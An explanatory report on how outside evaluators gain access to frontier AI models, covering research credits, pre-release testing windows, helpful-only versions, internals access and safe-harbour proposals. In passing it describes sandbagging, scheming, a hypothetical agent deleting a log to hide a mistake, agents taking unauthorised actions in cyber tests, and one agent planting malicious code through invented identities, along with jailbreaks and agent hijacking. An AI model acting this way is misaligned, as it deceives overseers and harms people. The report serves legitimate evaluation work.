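# How outside evaluators get access to frontier AI models and computing power

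## What evaluators need and what developers can grant

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, test them before release, and several now let outsiders test them too. External evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. They may be non-profits, firms, university groups or government institutes. Most frontier models run only on machines that the developer controls, so the access it grants limits what an evaluator can learn. That access may be a small amount of prepaid use of the public service, or a placement for a team inside the company for months.

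How much access an evaluator needs depends on what they want to know. They might ask, for example, whether a model could help a novice with a dangerous task, such as making a pathogen. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company invited a panel of specialists to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a less experienced novice. This method relies on experts to estimate the effect on novices. A more direct test would give the model to some novices, withhold it from others and compare how they did, but it would take longer and cost more.

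An evaluator needs computing power as well as a version of the model that will answer its questions. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone may download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could train the model further until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI ran that training itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results because, it said, few organisations beyond the large AI companies have the infrastructure and skill for such experiments. The assessors' advice changed the final procedure, but evaluators without the computing power to run such an experiment are limited to reviewing one that someone else has run.

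Evaluators also need information about the model. Suppose it gives a novice a useless answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the model may lack the capability, or that the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation) may forbid a better answer. An evaluator who has not seen the system prompt can't easily tell which. The developer's own test results also help, even in summary. For example, OpenAI once attested to an outside evaluator that the evaluator's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

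Evaluators need time because first impressions of a model are often wrong. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, the team combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

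People inside the company know things that no document records. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." Evaluators also need permission to publish, because unpublished findings do the public little good. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require its written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under those terms, an evaluator would need OpenAI's consent to publish a transcript of an unreleased model coaching a novice through a dangerous procedure.

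More of one resource only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access to the model can partly offset a short testing period, because each query then yields more. They also warn that evaluators who are short of time won't get through extra documents, and that evaluators who can only type prompts can't reliably find a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input), however many documents they have.

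### The main evaluators

A handful of organisations do much of this work:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how far AI systems can act on their own and speed up AI research; Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes it as living on donations and refusing pay from developers, though it accepts free model use.
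- Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.
- Transluce, a research lab, is checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which ask whether models behave as intended.
- SecureBio specialises in biological risk and built the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI cites among the outside evaluations it supports.
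- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, can bring national-security expertise to its tests, an advantage that UK AISI itself claims for state evaluators.
- US CAISI tests models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities under voluntary agreements with developers.

### Which version of the model

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. In the *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Early checkpoints let evaluators start testing sooner, and a series of them can show when a capability appeared. But if the developer then changes the model, the results describe a slightly different version from the one the public gets.

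A helpful-only model is a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. Developers make it by changing the later stages of training, where a model ordinarily learns to refuse. This version is nearly essential for the novice question, because when the ordinary model refuses to explain a laboratory step, the evaluator learns very little about whether it could.

Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen the user's prompts and the model's responses and block whatever looks dangerous. A developer can switch them off for an evaluator without changing the model, which may still refuse requests. Classifiers may also still block prompts or responses when an evaluator uses a helpful-only model.

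Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards on to learn what a novice can get from the product today, and with them off to learn what a novice could get once somebody bypasses the safeguards or steals the model. OpenAI had the organisations testing GPT-5 for biological and cyber risks do both.

### How deep the access goes

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. This is enough to ask the model a novice's questions step by step and have a virologist grade the replies. With the chain of thought, the evaluator can also look for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it has detected a test. Black-box testing can't cover every prompt, and a poor score may only mean that the evaluator asked badly.

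Grey-box access adds some internals or controls: token probabilities (the probability that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text), sampling settings, or fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. One thing this makes possible is measuring a capability directly instead of estimating it from repeated tries. Say the model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about a laboratory step with probability $p$, and answers at once, without reasoning first. A black-box evaluator has to ask $n$ times and count, with a standard error of

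$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model gives a particular answer with probability $p = 0.2$, estimating $p$ from a hundred queries gives a standard error of about 0.04, and reducing that to 0.01 takes 1,600 queries. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can get $p$ from a single query. Token probabilities help less with long written answers, because a correct protocol can be worded in too many ways to add up all their probabilities.

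White-box access lets evaluators use activations (the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it works), gradients (which show how the output would shift if those numbers or the weights changed) and custom training. With activations, they can build a probe, which is a small classifier. They record activations while the model answers honestly and while it follows an instruction to do badly, then train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe detects the second pattern when the model fails the dangerous questions, the model may be failing on purpose. The test isn't conclusive, since a probe trained on instructed failure may miss other kinds of deliberate failure.

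The line between grey-box and white-box access is a matter of convention. Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of activations as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for the full set. Stating which signals the evaluator can read is therefore safer than relying on the label. Charnock and colleagues also combine depth of access with information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, meant to fit the wording of the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

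Developers can grant white-box access without handing over the model's weights. The evaluator can send requests through an interface to the developer's servers or work on site, though a determined user might still extract secrets either way. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. That may be changing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes a November 2026 agreement under which Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse model internals at OpenAI. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is a bit closer to technical help than to an outside check.

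### Two meanings of "full access"

People use "full access" to mean access to the inside of a model and also access to the inside of a company. These are very different, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) puts both under the single heading of deep model access. For Anthropic, it lists the employee-level access that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, had recently received. For the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it lists the weights of its frontier model, which anyone can download.

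Evaluators can study some models without the developer's cooperation. Anybody with enough processors can run DeepSeek's model, read its activations and retrain it. METR's *Featured Research* page lists evaluations of models from DeepSeek and from Qwen, another Chinese model family, each labeled "No company involvement". An evaluator working this way could study the novice question as deeply as its resources allowed. But it would have no right to ask what was in the training data, or to see whether the company's monitoring would catch a novice misusing the hosted service.

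METR has also had access to Anthropic's internal information without, as far as anyone has said, access to the internals of its models. In autumn 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company provided interviews with researchers and sensitive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing. His list does not include weights or activations. This kind of access suits questions about the company's conduct and pace, which probing a model would not settle.

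Employee-level access means roughly the same access to internal systems, documents and staff as the developer's own risk team has. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a similar arrangement with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer for a long period. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) lists their tasks as verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process.

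The two kinds of access can overlap, since many employees run experiments on the models. In October 2026 METR asked for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). How much access to the model this includes depends on which employee is used for comparison.

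### The arrangements on offer

As recently as 2024, outside access was mostly informal. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act required risk assessments and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but didn't set minimum conditions for outside access, while the UK and the US had only non-binding proposals. In August 2024, OpenAI voluntarily promised the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, early access to its next model, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. There were also large informal exercises, such as the one described in OpenAI's filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, in which more than 100 outside testers had access to various snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its release.

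Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argued in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that decision-makers lacked the data and concepts to choose who should get what access. They proposed describing any grant of access by the part of the model it covers, what the recipient may do with that part, and who the recipient is. Duration and money also matter to an evaluator. The five arrangements below differ in all these respects.

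| Arrangement | What is granted | For how long | Who pays | What the developer fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring credits | Prepaid model or cloud use | Until a set date | Developer or cloud provider | Misuse of the model |
| Pre-release window | An unreleased model, sometimes without safeguards | Days to weeks | Developer, usually for model use | Leaks and a late launch |
| Compute loan | Processors or cluster time | A set period, then returned | Developer, state or funder | Less capacity for its own work |
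| Controlled interface | Chosen internals, with weights staying put | Usually one project | Developer, largely in staff time | Theft of weights or design |
| Employee-level access | Internal systems, documents and staff | Weeks to months | Evaluator's donors or the developer | Trade secrets reaching rivals |

Actual deals often combine several rows of the table. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR short-term access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information, such as how they were using those models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Apollo Research's 2026 agreement with OpenAI places a team of six inside the company for four months and provides computing power for the team's tests.

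*Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, drew on 39 experts and maps types of access to their risks in a matrix. But when RUSI gathered specialists again in May 2026, its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* recorded that the field still had no shared operational definition of access. A developer can therefore announce "deep access" and leave outsiders to work out from the terms which types of access it has granted.

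## Expiring credits for outside researchers

The smallest grant of access is an API credit, a prepaid balance on the developer's ordinary service. Anthropic and OpenAI both give these credits to outside researchers. An API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's own program send prompts to a model and collect the answers. The developer charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Anyone in a supported country can open an account and pay for the same service, so credits save researchers money but don't give them deeper access to the model. Researchers with credits mostly get black-box access to public models with the safeguards on, although OpenAI has also offered fine-tuning through its API.

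### The terms

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) invites applications from people working on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* covers more subjects, including fairness and the economic effects of AI, and favours early-stage researchers with little money or institutional support.

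| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,000, rarely more | Up to $1,000 |
| Review of applications | First Monday of each month | March, June, September and December |
| Expiry | Date set at issue, otherwise one year | One year, with no extension or renewal |
| Models | Standard public models | Any public model |
| Usage rules | Apply in full | Apply in full |

Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) set the expiry rule for all its free credits and forbid customers to transfer them. Two researchers with leftover credits therefore can't combine them in one account.

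Demand seems to have outgrown the programmes. On an earlier help page, *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, Anthropic gave alignment researchers an email address and promised to reply within a few business days. It now sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and it does not reply to unsuccessful applicants.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 2026, lists both programmes at $1,000, the same amount the institute recorded a year earlier. Of the other seven companies in the index, only Google DeepMind had a funding programme for outside safety researchers, which pays out $5 million to $15 million a year.

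### What $1,000 buys

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often the model can complete a long programming task as an agent. At each step, the evaluator's program sends the model the whole record of the run so far. If a run takes 40 steps and the record averages 50,000 tokens, the model reads 2 million tokens. If it also writes 100,000 tokens, the run costs $8 for input and $2 for output, or $10 in all. A $1,000 credit therefore pays for 100 runs at list price, or more if the developer discounts repeated input.

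If the model succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or five percentage points. The evaluator can say that the true rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. That is good enough to tell a capable agent from a hopeless one. It's much less useful for comparing two similar models, because splitting the credit leaves 50 runs for each and the standard error of the difference is then 10 points. The models would have to differ by about 20 points before the evaluator could be fairly confident that the gap was more than luck.

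Even this assumes that the runs are independent. Evaluators often try a model several times on each of a few tasks, and some tasks are simply harder than others. Say the 100 runs consist of ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and half of the variation in results comes from differences between the tasks. The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor of

$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

which leaves the evaluator with as much information as about 18 independent runs would give. The standard error for tasks of this kind in general is nearly 12 points.

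### Rare behaviour

Many safety questions concern things that a model does very occasionally. An agent might, for example, delete a log to hide a mistake once in every 1,000 runs. The probability of seeing this at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1 - 0.999^n$. For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

At $10 a run, about 3,000 runs would cost $30,000, or thirty credits. A single credit pays for 100 runs, which gives the evaluator less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour. If those 100 runs turn up nothing, the evaluator can rule out (with 95% confidence) only rates above about 3%, and a 3% rate would be alarming for an agent that does thousands of jobs a day.

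Seeing the behaviour once also doesn't show how often it happens. An evaluator who paid for 3,000 runs and found three cases could say only that the true rate was between about one in 5,000 and one in 340. Few people will read 3,000 agent transcripts to find those cases, so the evaluator would probably have another model screen them, which also uses tokens. If that model wrongly flags one run in a hundred, it produces about 30 false alarms alongside the three real cases.

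Evaluators can improve their odds of observing misbehavior by writing scenarios designed to elicit it. This makes sense if they want to know whether the model would ever delete the log. But they can't easily convert the rate of misbehavior in those scenarios into a rate for ordinary use.

The credit goes much further with short questions. A 1,000-token question with a 2,000-token answer, including reasoning, costs about 4.4 cents, so $1,000 pays for more than 22,000 of them. Looking for an answer that a model gives once in 1,000 tries would cost around $130. A student can do respectable work on how a model answers questions, including rare answers, but will quickly run out of money when studying what it does as an agent. This limit is a problem because developers now sell their models largely as agents.

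Professional evaluators can spend far more than a researcher's credit. For its FrontierMath Erdős run in September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI capped spending at $300 for each of 68 mathematics problems, or up to $20,400 per model. At that cap, a researcher's credit would cover three problems.

### What credits cost each side

A $1,000 credit probably costs the developer less than $1,000. If the researcher's requests run on processors that would otherwise be idle, the developer pays for little more than electricity. When paying customers want every processor, the developer loses roughly what it would have charged them for the same computing time.

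Vetting applications may well cost more than the computing. If Anthropic spent ten minutes on each of 2,000 applications, vetting them would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person. This helps explain why rejected applicants get no reply, though sending a form letter would take little time.

The risk of misuse is harder to estimate. A request from someone testing whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen looks just like a request from a novice who wants to make one. Anthropic does a biosecurity assessment of applications to AI for Science, a sister programme that gives credits to scientists. It also takes a permanent licence to train models on the data that recipients produce. An evaluator would have good reason to refuse this condition, since a model trained on a test tends to do better on it later. Anthropic's description of its safety programme mentions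 neither requirement.

An evaluator who misses OpenAI's March review waits until June, and OpenAI then takes four to six weeks after its decision to deliver the credit. By then, the model they planned to test may have a successor. Because credit expires after a year, researchers must either spend it on the current model and have none left for the next, or save it for the next model and risk losing it. Anthropic applies the same one-year limit to credits that customers buy.

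A developer can also withdraw a model halfway through a project. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after a White House directive banned foreign nationals from using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Researchers could still have spent unused credits on Anthropic's other models, but a half-finished set of results on Fable 5 is hard to use. Anthropic does restore access to some models it has retired in the ordinary way, on request and at the standard price.

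Researchers who need another grant for their next project also have an incentive to stay on good terms with the company, which can refuse them without giving reasons. Mozilla warned in 2024 that developers, as gatekeepers of these programmes, could favour research that fits their own priorities or threatens them less commercially. This can happen without bad faith, because a company that funds the topics it considers high priority will leave out topics it hasn't thought of.

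### Tests that break the rules

Much of the most useful safety testing involves asking models for things that the usage rules forbid. OpenAI's listed research interests include how people might misuse its API and what kinds of red teaming would help, but researchers who receive its credits must still follow the usage policies. If the company suspends an account by mistake, the researcher can appeal through its help centre.

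Anthropic gives recipients no exemption from its usage policy, and its enforcement team acts whenever the share of an organisation's prompts that break the rules passes a threshold. This threshold seems likely to catch honest testers first, because an account set up for jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) will have a very high violation rate, while a careful criminal can hide a few bad requests among many harmless ones. Anthropic also advises research groups to share a single account, so one member's tests could end the whole group's access.

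Anthropic offers two ways round this. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption for them. Others can apply to a bounty programme, which pays people for the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but lets them disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Neither route works well for an independent researcher who knows nobody at the company and wants to publish a jailbreak study.

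OpenAI (2026) also launched a public bounty programme in March, which pays for certain safety flaws, such as text planted by an attacker that hijacks a user's agent. The hijack has to work at least half the time, which excludes the rare failures discussed above. The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs separate campaigns on them for selected applicants. In its *Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that works across its biology questions, from $25,000 to $50,000. That is fifty times OpenAI's largest ordinary research credit, but researchers who try hard and fail get no reward, even though they have also learned something about the safeguards.

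### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers for two voluntary promises to people who test released models in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbour. The developer would promise not to sue such testers under the US laws against unauthorised computer access and against getting round technical locks, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their research. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects their accounts. It commits the developer to

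- allow research even when the results may hurt the company;
- have applications for access reviewed independently, openly and promptly;
- give suspended researchers a transparent appeal;
- restore the accounts of those it penalised for good-faith work.

In return, testers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone.

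The 23 authors knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers. The best-documented case is an artist whose account Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended after he showed that its system reproduced copyrighted images. The authors' evidence came from their own circle, and they acknowledged that they hadn't heard from people the rules had deterred entirely. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. It's therefore unclear how often developers punish researchers, but a researcher whose other projects depend on the same account may avoid even a small risk.

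Attackers could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, and that anyone who had broken the disclosure rules would lose it. They argue that this would mean little if the developer were the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

I find this answer convincing for lawsuits and weaker for suspensions.

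A court can take months to decide whether somebody acted in good faith, but a developer that sees a stream of questions about pathogens has to decide at once and can't take back an answer. Under the proposal, universities or other trusted bodies would handle any exemptions that need advance review. Each body would vouch for its own researchers, use its own API keys (the codes that identify an account) and answer for any misuse. The developer could then hold that body responsible, although it could still pick friendly partners.

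The promises would have limits even if every developer made them. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't protect a tester from prosecution, and producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose. Testers would also still have to get past refusals and classifiers.

After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a shorter post on the proposal by some of the same authors, noted that the developer Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive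 protection for outside evaluation.

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many firms, has published standard wording for companies that want to make the legal promise. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue over it. The statement covers only research that testers report to the company while its programme is active. It gives them no right of appeal and doesn't require the company to restore a suspended account. HackerOne's record of a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since retired marks the security safe harbour as "true" but leaves the AI safe harbour field empty. That record doesn't establish what protection Anthropic's current bounty programme gives.

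The credit programmes meet only some of the 2024 proposal's technical recommendations. OpenAI offers suspended researchers an appeal, and Anthropic reviews applications every month. But both companies still choose the recipients themselves, and Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators of its staff favours well-connected researchers, who Longpre and colleagues thought already had an advantage.

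## A few days or weeks with a model before release

Researchers who rely on credits have to wait until a model is public. Some evaluators can test it a few days or weeks before release. If they find a serious problem, the developer can still retrain the model, tighten its safeguards or postpone the launch. But evaluators have little time, and testing a frontier model involves a lot of work besides running the tests.

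### From the first checkpoint to the system card

In one of the better-documented cases, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. That left OpenAI six days to act on them before it released the model on 7 August. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* includes these dates in a list of testing periods, which the blogger miclchen drafted with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked.

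The evaluator first connects the checkpoint to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and returns the results to it. A scaffold that worked with the last model may fail with the new one because the settings or message formats have changed. The evaluator also has to check that the developer's rate limits (caps on how many requests it will accept per minute) allow enough long runs at once.

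The evaluator then works on elicitation, which means improving the model's prompts and tools so that it performs as well as it can. This can change the result a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test. Extra processors don't speed up elicitation much, because the evaluator has to see how one scaffold fails before building a better one. If a long task takes the model most of a day, a working week allows about five attempts.

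A model can fail a task because a tool crashes or the grading program rejects a correct answer. It can also pass by exploiting a mistake in the grading program. Evaluators find these faults by reading transcripts, then fix them and run the affected tasks again.

Evaluators then need to repeat their tests. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. One success shows that a model can complete the attack. But three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), so UK AISI would need many more attempts to tell whether the next model was better.

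Finally, the evaluator writes up the findings and the developer summarises them in the system card, sometimes very briefly. In the opening pages of the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that METR's external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about the models' ability to automate AI research. That sentence doesn't indicate how thorough METR's testing was.

### What a one-week window leaves out

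Setup and writing up take about as long in a short window as in a long one. If together they take two working days, a one-week window leaves three days for testing and a four-week window leaves eighteen, or six times as many. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to miclchen's list, which would have left one day for testing on the same assumption.

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. These evaluators can use basic prompting and existing benchmarks, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold for that model or re-run what failed.

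The lack of new tests matters most when a model does suspiciously well on the old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in Apollo Research's tests in 2025, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Working out whether a model is honest or just aware of the test can take new experiments. Apollo also had little time with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time and decided not to give any formal assessment. This was probably more useful to readers than a hurried report that it had found no problems.

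Evaluators with little time also miss infrequent behaviour. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs during its cyber tests (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). If every run had the same independent chance of such an action, an evaluator with time for only 20 runs would have had a nearly one-in-five chance of seeing none.

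Developers' own staff also work under time pressure. Anthropic's conclusions in the Opus 4.6 card include a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic also repeats there an earlier warning that it is becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models have crossed its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Frontier models are getting closer to such thresholds, and a model close to one needs more time than the quick test that may be enough for a model far below it.

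### How long the windows have been

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 entry in this table comes from Charnock and colleagues. The other lengths come from miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen asks readers who need verified figures to check the originals, so the table is provisional.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
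| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
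| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, for two checkpoints |

The reported length of some access periods depends on how people count. OpenAI's 15 days for o3 would match METR's three weeks if OpenAI meant working days. Charnock and colleagues give the Sonnet 4.5 window as less than a week in one place and as one week in another. UK AISI received that model seven days before its launch, but an evaluator has to stop testing before launch to give the developer time to read the results.

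The longest periods in the table are METR's at OpenAI, and none of Anthropic's lasted more than eight days. Developers often don't publish the length of a window, so the table isn't a sound basis for ranking the two companies. None of the tests listed lasted the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

Outside testing continued with later models. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that UK AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

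### Getting more from the same number of days

Evaluators can get more done in a short window if the developer removes the obstacles that ordinary users face. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the public version of Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. With access to a helpful-only version and the classifiers off, an evaluator could have measured Fable 5 itself.

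Raw chains of thought save evaluators time in debugging. If a model fails a task, they can read its reasoning to see whether it misunderstood the instructions, decided not to help, or tried but lacked the skill. Without the reasoning, they might need dozens more runs to find out.

UK AISI received most of these things when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. OpenAI provided helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also disabled particular safeguards on request, so that testers could attack one part of the system at a time. Testers could also read the chains of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, the models that check conversations for misuse. Testers who can see why a monitor let a prompt through have a much better idea of what to try next.

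OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts, so UK AISI could keep testing after its attempts were flagged. By the end of the work, UK AISI could find universal jailbreaks only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned long before succeeding.

Turning off a model's safeguards is risky, so an evaluator who asks for this has to be able to contain the model. UK AISI disabled the developers' cyber safeguards and deliberately left the agents connected to the internet in tests it reported in August 2026. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

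The easiest addition is an attestation, a written statement from the developer about its own test results, like the one OpenAI gave METR in 2025. The developer has usually tested the model for longer and with better tools than the evaluator, so an attestation is useful to the extent that the evaluator can trust it.

Imagine that an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Their one-week test would miss the capability 30% of the time, but never finds a capability that isn't there. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to

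$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} \approx 7\%$$

Suppose the developer now attests that its internal tests found nothing either. If those tests miss the capability 10% of the time, and their errors are independent of the evaluator's, an honest attestation reduces the chance that the model has the capability to about 0.7%. If the developer would sign half the time even when its tests had found the capability, the chance is still about 4%. The value of the attestation therefore depends heavily on the developer's honesty. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because developers and evaluators often use similar benchmarks and could both miss the same thing.

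Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure about internal testing. At the lowest, the developer gives yes-or-no attestations. At the next, it describes its methods, which would let the evaluator judge how often the tests are likely to miss something. At the highest, it shares full reports and transcripts.

### Voluntary agreements with government institutes

Government institutes get access to models before release under voluntary agreements. When the US AI Safety Institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST, the standards agency that houses it, said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The two institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes.

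Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of British MPs found the UK institute could not get some companies' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

By 2026, the British institute was getting early access to some of the most powerful models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Mythos and Fable before release. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited the institute's tests of the model to warn companies that hacking was about to become easier.

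On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. According to TNW, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organisations had received it. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly, but the reason it gave, as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

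That reason only restates the restriction. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a US government review, yet UK AISI was still allowed to test it.

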